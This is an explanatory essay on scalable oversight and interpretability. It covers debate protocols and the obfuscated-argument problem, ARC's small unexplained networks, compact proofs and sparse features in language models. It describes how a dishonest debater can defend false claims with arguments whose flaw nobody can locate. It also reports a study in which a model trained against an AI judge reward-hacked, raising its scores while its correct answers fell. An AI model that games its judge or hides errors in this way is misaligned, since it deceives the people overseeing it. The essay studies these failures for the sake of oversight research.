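Calling the increase in length exponential requires a lower bound, which the obvious candidates don't provide. The depth separation theorems are about circuits with few layers, whereas human reasons can have any number of intermediate steps. Barnes and Christiano started from theorems about debate. Two debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and cross-examination extends this to problems whose solutions are exponentially long. These theorems show what all-powerful debaters could do with an exponentially long argument, but not that a network somebody can actually run ever reaches a correct answer for which every understandable argument is that long.

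The pigeonhole principle is a closer comparison, since its resolution proofs are exponentially long because resolution cannot introduce new terms. A version of a model's reasoning that people could follow might grow in the same way if it had to use a fixed vocabulary. But people do learn new terms, and no exponential lower bound is known for proofs that can introduce definitions freely.

The length of a proof that a number is prime also depends on the reader's vocabulary. To convince someone who knows only long division that a 617-digit number is prime, one could try every possible divisor up to its square root, which has 309 digits. Number theory supplies proofs whose length grows only polynomially with the number of digits. The reader must first learn some theorems, but only once.

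Neither the exponential estimate nor the polynomial one settles how long reasons must be when each step has to make sense to a person. The exponential estimate is plausible for a reader who lacks the model's concepts and cannot acquire them, but there is no proof that people are ever in that position. The polynomial estimate is reliable, but it applies to steps that people can check without understanding what they are about.

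### Why length matters to the debaters

The length of an argument hardly matters to the judge of a debate, who looks at only one step of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge has to read when both debaters have unlimited computing power. One debater writes out a circuit's trace, the other points to a wrong gate, and the judge reads that gate's address, claimed value and two inputs, which comes to log₂(size) + 3 bits. That is 37 bits for 14 billion gates and 70 for 10^20. A circuit with 2^1,000 gates, which nobody could build, would need only 1,003.

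In the protocol with a single human oracle, the debaters have to write out and search the whole transcript in a form that a person can judge. If translation into that form turns 14 billion steps into 10^20, the judge's work hardly changes, but no debater can write a transcript that long.

Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore add a second oracle to the model. The human oracle now answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The second oracle represents the debaters' quick heuristics. It agrees with the human oracle whenever that oracle answers "yes" or "no", and it also answers some questions that people cannot. A program can break down each question for the second oracle into questions for people, and the work this takes depends on the question's length.

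A recursive debate can test a long argument without writing all of it out. Suppose a model's case that White stands better in a chess position has 1,000 steps, such as "this endgame is a draw", each of which the model judges at a glance but needs another 1,000 steps to explain to the judge. A complete transcript that the judge could follow would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, system A writes only the 1,000 steps at the top, and system B disputes one of them. A then expands that step into its 1,000 smaller ones, B disputes one of these, and the judge checks it. A has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four levels of 1,000 steps each, A would write 4,000 instead of a trillion.

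All of this depends on B knowing which step to dispute. Suppose the debaters' oracle has no answer to any of the 1,000 questions at the top. A can still write down an answer to each, and exactly one may be false without either system knowing which. If B picks at random, its chance of finding the false answer is one in 1,000, or one in a trillion if A can do the same at all four levels. To be sure of finding the false step, B would have to expand everything, the work that recursion was supposed to avoid.

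### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests show that it is not prime without revealing its prime factors, and no published method could find them in a reasonable time.

The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors, and supports this with the result of such a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the dishonest debater picks a number X that the smaller factor is equally likely to be above or below, then claims that there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root of the original number. One of these claims is false. If the honest debater could reliably identify the false claim each time the range was narrowed,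 they could factor the number. After 20 rounds of halving, the error is in one of about a million ranges, and anyone who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

The dishonest debater can also say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that it is hard to tell which. The two situations look alike to the judge. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that experts can find mistakes in a short proof but cannot factor large numbers. If nobody can point to an error, that counts in favour of the proof but is little evidence that the list of ranges is correct.

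They also give a recipe for defending any false claim F. A debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it does not imply F, and if A is false, the first claim is wrong but the second holds automatically. To defend A, the debater picks another such statement B and argues that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. The claim "A implies F" can be split in the same way with a third statement. This gives four claims, and ten rounds give 1,024, still with exactly one false. The recipe works for as long as the debaters can find relevant statements whose truth they cannot settle.

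B can try to expose A's bluff by asking a question whose answer B already knows. In the RSA case, B could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of A whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If A confidently says no, B reveals the factor. Brown-Cohen and Irving call such a question a trapdoor instance and show that B cannot always make one. For example, if a puzzle asks for an input that a hash function maps to one preset value, making up such a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. If the target value can vary, B can choose an input first and compute the target from it. A could also reply that it doesn't know. To count that against A, B would need to show that the invented question is as hard as the disputed one, and Brown-Cohen and Irving told a reader that they did not know how to formalise this.

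### What happened when people debated physics

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem in debates where people argued for right and wrong answers to physics puzzles, for example about icebergs, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong, so the puzzles were hard for them. Early on, dishonest debaters won by evading questions or exploiting ambiguous words. New rules prevented much of this. One required a team-mate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate to explain what a statement meant, which made it harder for debaters to change its meaning later.

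None of the new debate rules eliminated obfuscated arguments. For every physics question studied, it seemed possible to build a dishonest argument that nobody could tell from an honest one without going through every step. This finding is based on arguments that skilled debaters constructed, not on a measured error rate. According to a reply to a reader's question, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could spot the flaws.

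The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out. In the steps that had reached the bottom, the debaters disagreed at most over whether a statement was practically certain or 96 per cent likely. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to decide for the honest side, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

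The more steps an argument needs, the more reliable each one must be. If an argument needs all of its 30 steps, and each is independently 96 per cent likely to be right, the whole argument is only 29 per cent likely to be right. To raise that to 90 per cent, each step must be 99.65 per cent likely to be right, or 99.99 per cent if there are 1,000 steps. A multiplication can easily be that reliable, but a judgement about the forces on an iceberg may not be. Translating a computation into steps that mean something to people can therefore make the argument longer and each step less certain.

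Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish a claim only if its argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. The difficulty arises when a model's concepts let it produce the answer quickly but do not help it find mistakes in the version written for people, which it has to defend. This can happen even when every step is clear to the judge.

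### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), system A, the prover, still splits its claim into sub-claims. System B, the estimator, states how likely the various combinations of true and false sub-claims are, and no longer has to find a false one. A then picks a sub-claim and says whether B's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. In each round, A gains if B's new estimates move away from the old one in the direction A named, and loses if they move the other way. A person judges the last sub-claim. The stakes rise each round, so an inconsistency late in the debate outweighs whatever B gained earlier.

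Suppose A defends a false conclusion with ten sub-claims that must all be true, and neither system knows which one is false. B can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. This implies that the conclusion is false, and A can gain little by challenging B's estimates. If the sub-claim A picks is true, as it probably is, B's estimate of a 90 per cent chance that it is true is off by only 10 percentage points.

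But B can say the same about a sound argument. If all ten sub-claims are true, B's estimate for each is off by only 10 points, yet B is completely wrong about the conclusion. To give an honest A a fair chance, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require its argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, changing each sub-answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. The ten-link chain has ρ = 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each link can add up to certain failure. A claim that rests on the majority of published studies, two thirds of which support it, has ρ = 4, because at least a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to reverse the majority.

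For debates with d levels, the theorem has two halves:

- If A can answer every sub-claim and its argument is ρ-stable, A can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d + 1), whatever B does.
- For any A, there is a B that holds A's average earnings to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions A answers correctly, plus a small margin η.

A therefore does best by answering nearly all questions truthfully. The second half does not require stability, so a dishonest prover cannot win by making its argument fragile.

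The theorem holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get an individual debate wrong. The bound on B's size grows like 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and a 90-digit number for 99. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it builds B using the correct answers. Nobody has those during training, so training would still have to find such an estimator without them. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the theorem's first version, and the condition above is the corrected one.

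Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that break questions into parts. Barnes thought the problem had always been telling sound but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can always stay safe by rejecting both. Prover-estimator debate does something like this, so an honest debater whose only argument is a long chain of lemmas will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol cannot distinguish true from false claims when the arguments are unstable, and suggest handling mathematical sub-claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

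Barnes sees two ways around the problem. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because most things a debater knows also have a compact and stable argument. The physics debaters, for example, might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second is that someone might find a protocol that detects whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to locate a flaw if it had one. The primality proof and the list of ranges differ in this respect, and neither length nor stability captures the difference.

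### Experiments with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou were the first to train language models on the full prover-estimator game. They used questions about long texts, with answers a program could check. They matched the rewards to the theory, but the incentives did not work as intended.

Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. When they trained a single model to get high scores from the judge, the scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. When they trained two models to debate, correct answers increased along with the scores. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with advice from a single model on tasks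 in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped weaker judges more than advice did, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. In one successful pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the debater and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash was the judge.

These successes are evidence that debate can reward truth when a task has a checkable answer, but they are weak evidence about obfuscation, which requires a long argument with a flaw that even the strongest participant cannot find.

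### How much a stable argument saves

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the betting game with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that one.

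Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and that a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 papers support it, a single error overturns the result, and Bob's chance may be only one in 50. He can then object that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

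The general rule works for any way of combining sub-claims, and Bob only has to know how the conclusion depends on them, not which ones are false. He gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Within that constraint, he makes the sum of all the weights, ρ, as small as possible. He then picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice is hiding errors that reverse the conclusion, he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. This ρ is the same as the one in the stability condition.

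With d levels, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over five levels and ρ = 4, the full tree has about 9.5 billion end points, but each debate has at least one chance in 1,024 of exposing a lie, so 3,000 debates will expose it with a probability of about 95 per cent. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for every individual question, and each side's honest strategy is its best whatever the other side does. Alice still has to know the correct answers to her sub-claims, so the protocol doesn't help a model that knows the conclusion but not the steps people would use to reach it.

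Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it consults human judgement only through questions and answers. For a given tree whose end points are all different questions, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d answers, even if they can see the whole tree. To need fewer, a protocol would have to use knowledge of how human judgement works, which Li and colleagues consider implausible, or find a way for Bob to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

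In the example with 99 sub-claims and ρ = 4, a tree with N end points takes roughly N^0.3 debates per expected catch. A trillion end points would take about 4,000. If the exponential estimate were right and a translation had 2^1,000 end points, it would take around 2^300 debates. When every sub-claim has to be true, as in a chain of lemmas, ρ equals the number of sub-claims, and this approach does not reduce the number of debates needed.

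## Small networks whose every step is known but which remain unexplained

Checkable reasons can be hard to find even for a network small enough to run by hand. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs one simple task with numbers. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432, and ARC has not managed to explain it.

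### The second-largest number in a list

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.3, 1.1, 0.7, the right answer is position 3.

The network reads the list one number at a time and keeps a state of d values, which all start at zero. For each new number, d ReLU units each compute an output from the old state and the new number, with no added constant, and these outputs become the new state. After the last number, weighted sums of the state give each position a score, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The network uses the same weights at every step, so for lists of n numbers it has d^2 + d weights for updating the state and n × d for the scores. The total is 10 parameters for d = 2 and n = 2, 32 for d = 4 and n = 3, and 432 for d = 16 and n = 10.

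A person could unroll even the largest of the three by hand. Processing each number on the list takes 256 + 16 multiplications and computing the scores takes 160, so the whole trace needs at most 10 × (256 + 16) + 160 = 2,880 multiplications. At ten seconds each, they would take one person eight hours, and a second person could check them all the next day.

### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC asks for an estimate of how often the network is right on random lists, rather than an explanation that people find illuminating. Each number in a list is drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve around zero). The estimate must be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows deductively from the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of the centre's researchers, says that the word has no clear definition but offers a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that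 unseen behaviour resembles what has been seen. Running the network on 100 lists and assuming that the rest are similar breaks this rule. One very crude estimate that follows it is that a network with ten positions to choose from is right 10 per cent of the time.

One of ARC's two ways of grading such estimates is to compare their error and the computation they take with those of plain sampling. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and the 29 million multiplications take a computer a fraction of a second. A mechanistic method has to come at least as close for the same amount of computation, on average over many similar networks, since a single estimate can be close by luck. ARC conjectures that such a method always exists, if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure.

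The other is surprise accounting, which Jacob Hilton (2024) described in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It adds two quantities, both measured in bits. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, roughly the number of yes-or-no facts it needs that could have turned out otherwise. The second is how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation.

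Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight input bits. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final gate joins them. The circuit looks random but outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves match up in a regular way | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
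| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row accounts for everything, because the second half is then the exact negation of the first, and "A or not A" is always true. Hilton had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it, so a shorter explanation could exist only by accident. ARC calls a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization training used to select it. Nobody can measure that number exactly, but it cannot exceed the number of bits the weights take up.

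### Ten parameters, six regions

The 10-parameter network's task is to pick the smaller of two numbers, a and b. ARC built an ideal version by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1. After processing the first number, its state is (a, 0) if a is positive and (0, −a) if a is negative. After the second, it is (max(0, b − a), max(0, a − b)) in either case. The score is b − a for position 1 and a − b for position 2, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

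The trained network only approximates this. Its second score minus its first is a piecewise linear function of a and b, with six linear regions that are wedges meeting at the origin. In each wedge the difference equals p·a − q·b for some positive p and q. In four of the wedges, knowing which of p and q is larger is enough to prove the answer right. For example, if b is positive and larger than a, then q > p guarantees a negative difference, so position 1 wins. The other two wedges contain the inputs where a and b are nearly equal. There p and q agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in a thin sliver of inputs on each side of the origin. Together the slivers cover 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Estimating the error rate this well by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

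The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise. ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the rough sizes of four of them, 4 for the comparisons of p with q, and 22 for the two near-equalities (11 each). Training probably had to produce those near-equalities, so 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

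### Why the list of regions stops working

ARC calls this analysis "brute force" because it goes through the regions one by one. The small network has two units and runs for two steps, so there are four decisions about whether a unit is active, and these produce only six regions. The 432-parameter network has 160 such decisions. Most of the 2^160 combinations cannot occur. After the first number, for example, only its sign matters, which leaves 2 patterns instead of 65,536. But the number of regions still grows exponentially with depth. At one bit or more per region, the surprise would soon far exceed the size of the weights, which is 13,824 bits at 32 bits each. A region-by-region account is a kind of flattening, and it becomes too long for the same reason.

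The 32-parameter network, which handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time, is already too deep to explain just by listing cases. ARC used approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several, and the resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, though it is less sure. The analysis also led to a hand-built network of this type with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

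### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

For the 432-parameter network, which is right 95.3 per cent of the time, ARC turned to features, values inside the network that respond to something a person can name. Two of the sixteen units, numbers 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. With slightly idealised weights, unit 2 adds up the old values of both units, and unit 4 takes the new number, subtracts that same sum, and replaces a negative result with zero. On the list 0.3, 1.1, 0.7, 1.6 they go through these values:

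| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. A proof takes two lines and works for lists of any length, much like the one for the parity chain. If the sum was the maximum before, adding any excess from the new number gives the new maximum.

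Three more units build on these two. Unit 7 holds how far the newest number falls short of the running maximum. Units 6 and 1 hold similar distances from a maximum that leaves out one recent number. These leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then becomes the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that uses 22 units to form all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

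But the trained network has only 16 units, and ARC could not match most of them to units in the hand-built one. The descriptions of the first five are approximate, and the errors matter more as the units become more complicated. Most of the remaining 11 are densely connected, so no small group can be studied separately. So the account in terms of running maxima is readable and partly proved, but it does not yet give an estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC has publicly challenged others to produce an estimate that matches sampling, which it would regard as a major research breakthrough.

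### A claim about all lists

For a single list of ten numbers, a reader can check that the 432-parameter network's answer is the second-largest by looking at the list, and can check that the network computes that answer by doing eight hours of arithmetic. Both of ARC's standards concern how often the network is right over all lists, which no single trace can show. A million traces would be excellent statistical evidence but would still not count as mechanistic. The network is therefore hard to explain partly because the claim covers all lists, and this would be just as demanding if every unit had a clear meaning.

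The standards also do not require that a person could follow the estimate, only that it is accurate and takes little enough computation. ARC describes its own approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". ARC's failure to find an estimate is therefore only indirect evidence that the steps mean nothing to people. The 11 unmatched units are more direct evidence, but people may yet find a way to describe them.

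### Attempts at the challenge

Readers began analysing the network in the comments to *AlgZoo*. One found that the combined input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 from the previous state is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation in those values, though closer to 95 per cent in some subsets of cases. The commenter had only partly worked out how the network's weights produce this pattern and had not looked at ten of the other units.

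Martin Keane found that the network is right every time if all numbers except the two largest are set to zero. With only two nonzero numbers, the pattern of active units becomes quite stable, and the steps after the second number merge into a single linear map for each pair of positions. There are 90 such pairs, few enough to list. Keane describes the state as moving along a spiral with each step, with its angle encoding a position. A smaller correction separates lists where the largest number comes before the second largest from lists where it comes after.

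Someone replied asking Keane to turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then posted a further analysis, unsure whether it was what had been asked for. The simplification also leaves out what an estimate needs most, the influence of the other eight numbers. If the network never errs on the two largest numbers alone, that influence must account for its 4.7 per cent error rate.

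Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. Later in 2026 ARC wrote that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models", and it launched a contest with prizes of at least $100,000 for estimating the average outputs of networks with random weights instead. ARC's own methods beat sampling on very wide random networks but break down as depth grows. One entry, skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), reached a mean squared error about 2.7 times smaller than the contest's sampling reference. It did so by running every network on the same set of well-spread inputs, so beating plain sampling does not require insight into how a particular network works.

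Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, still holds that neural networks differ from other computations only in being more complex. In *Returning to ARC* he calls a current language model "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic" but considers it very likely that a good explanation exists in principle. He gives less than even odds to a second assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. The 432-parameter network bears mainly on this second assumption, because it was easy to train, but several people have tried to explain it and so far failed.

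### Small networks that people have explained

Other trained networks are more readable. A well-studied example is addition modulo a fixed number, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks trained on this task represent each number as an angle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Other networks, trained in much the same way, use the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. The midpoint's direction from the centre also determines the sum, but the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart, and for opposite numbers it has no direction. These networks often run several imperfect copies of the method side by side. People have words for the quantities in both methods, but they can learn which method a network uses only by examining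 that network.

An explanation of a network's mechanism may also fail to recover the rule behind its training data. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* reports on a small network that the researcher Stephen Casper set as a puzzle. The solvers worked out how the network labels its inputs, but not the function that produced its training labels. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover that function from the network because the network had never learned it.

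The clearest measurement of what understanding contributes comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 parameters, nearly twenty times as many as ARC's unexplained one, but only one layer. That layer takes a weighted average of the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number smaller by one. The largest number therefore dominates the average, and the network copies it to the output.

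Gross and colleagues then used 102 strategies to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's parts separately and check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
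| Also use the pattern of the weights | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding the parts' errors more tightly | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It works because the output depends on a weighted average, so a network that is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers must also be right on the mixed ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a general test for explanations found by other means, since a faithful explanation should lead to a short proof and a tight bound.

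The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is not quite complete, and a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues replaced several of the network's weight tables with simplified versions, each nearly right. The small errors mostly don't accumulate in practice, but a proof that covers their worst combination guarantees almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't accumulate.

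ARC concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Mathematicians face a similar problem with the digits of π, which look random although nobody can prove that each digit appears a tenth of the time. ARC would accept an argument that treats the leftover errors as random until somebody points out a pattern in them. Gabriel Wu produced an estimate of this kind for the same task, and it is much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs are. The conclusion of such an argument may have to change when someone finds a new pattern.

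### A microprocessor recorded in full

In all these cases, a failure to explain a network might mean that no explanation in human terms exists. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ruled this out by studying a machine that engineers understand completely. The MOS 6502 chip and a close variant, the 6507, ran the Apple I and the Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its connections, making it possible to simulate each of its 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, in effect a complete trace, while the chip boots Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

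Jonas and Kording analysed this record with the standard methods of neuroscience. They disabled the transistors one at a time, which made no difference for 1,565 of them and stopped all three games for 1,560. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two bits, that one game happens to need while starting up, so it would be misleading to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". A few transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of them had anything directly to do with brightness. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few signals correctly picked out the chip's clock and the signal that separates reading from writing, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

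Engineers understand the chip as a hierarchy. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders belong to a unit that does arithmetic on values held in registers. Engineers have a name for each part and know how its output depends on its inputs. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy, although the data were complete.

The comparison shows that failing to find a hierarchy like the chip's in a trained network with a given set of methods is weak evidence that none exists. It cannot show that the network has one, because people designed the chip out of parts they already had names for, and nobody designed the network that way. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they recorded only the start of three games, and that a task that repeated a single operation might have made the role of each transistor clearer. Researchers can choose the inputs to a neural network freely, which is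 how Keane found that two numbers at a time are much easier to follow than ten.

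## Whether the internal values of language models have human meaning

ARC's networks learned from lists of random numbers, so nothing in their training favoured concepts that people have words for. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its internal values are more likely to match human concepts. Experiments can measure how often they match, and the published results changed a lot between 2023 and 2026.

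Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the current token with a row of hidden units called neurons. Both parts read from the residual stream, a long list of numbers that the model keeps for each token, and add their results to it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Researchers at Anthropic rated how well a person could understand neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

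The usual explanation was superposition. If a network has more concepts than neurons, it can store each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. Each entry of a trace would then mix several concepts, which a reader would have to separate before interpreting it.

### Replacing neurons with features

Attribution graphs use a second network to separate the mixtures. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and tested them on an 18-layer language model. The team trains a transcoder, a network that receives the same input as an MLP and learns to predict its output. The transcoder has far more units than the MLP, but only a few may be active at once, which pushes each unit to specialise. Researchers look at the texts that activate a unit most strongly and try to name what they have in common. A unit they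 can name is called a feature. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

To explain the answer to one prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns and some rescaling factors at their values on that prompt. *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, explains that all effects of one feature on another are then linear. The researchers can therefore split any feature's value into contributions from earlier features and draw these as a graph.

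The standard example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that analyses of three models found very similar circuits, in which the model first recalls Texas and then its capital, Austin. A person can judge both steps as claims about geography.

A transcoder never predicts an MLP's output perfectly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which hold whatever the features fail to account for. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for making such graphs, lists these nodes alongside the features and the input tokens. Suppose a later feature has the value 10, of which named features contribute 7 and an error node contributes 3. The sum is exact, but nobody can say what the 3 stands for. Leaving out the error node would make the graph fully readable, but its contributions would no longer add up to what the model computed.

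Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as partially revealing the steps a model took. The method also freezes the attention patterns, so a graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

Researchers usually can't measure how closely learned features match a network's real units, because they don't know what the real units are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model whose units are known. They trained five layers on short children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time, which made the neurons readable. They then trained a transcoder, which learns to map an MLP's input to its output, on one of the MLPs, with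 the same number of units and the same limit on active ones. The cosine similarity between a neuron's output and that of the closest feature averaged 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees, where 1 would be a perfect match. Sparse autoencoders, an older method that learns to reconstruct activations instead, reached 0.465. So even with the right size and sparsity, the learned features were recognisable but inexact copies of the neurons.

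Inexact copies of a language model's internal values can worsen its predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a whole circuit would mean inserting several autoencoders. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, mostly agreed but also wanted to measure whether people can state exactly when each feature is active. He described progress as improving the trade-off between accuracy and this second measure.

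That trade-off matters because a trace can be checked reliably only if its entries are exact or nearly so, as with the tent map. A graph with error nodes has a remainder at many of its steps. This remainder may be harmless noise or may have determined the answer, and a reader cannot tell which from the names of the other features.

### Training a model with few connections

One way to avoid error nodes is to train a model whose own parts are readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it hard for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

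They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction error.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, all of which can be explained. One early neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's value to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

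A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Someone who understands these steps can see a flaw in them. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the circuit should treat a long enough nested list as flat. When Gao and colleagues tried long lists, the complete model failed as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Understanding what the steps mean showed that a claim of correctness was false, which checking the arithmetic could not have done.

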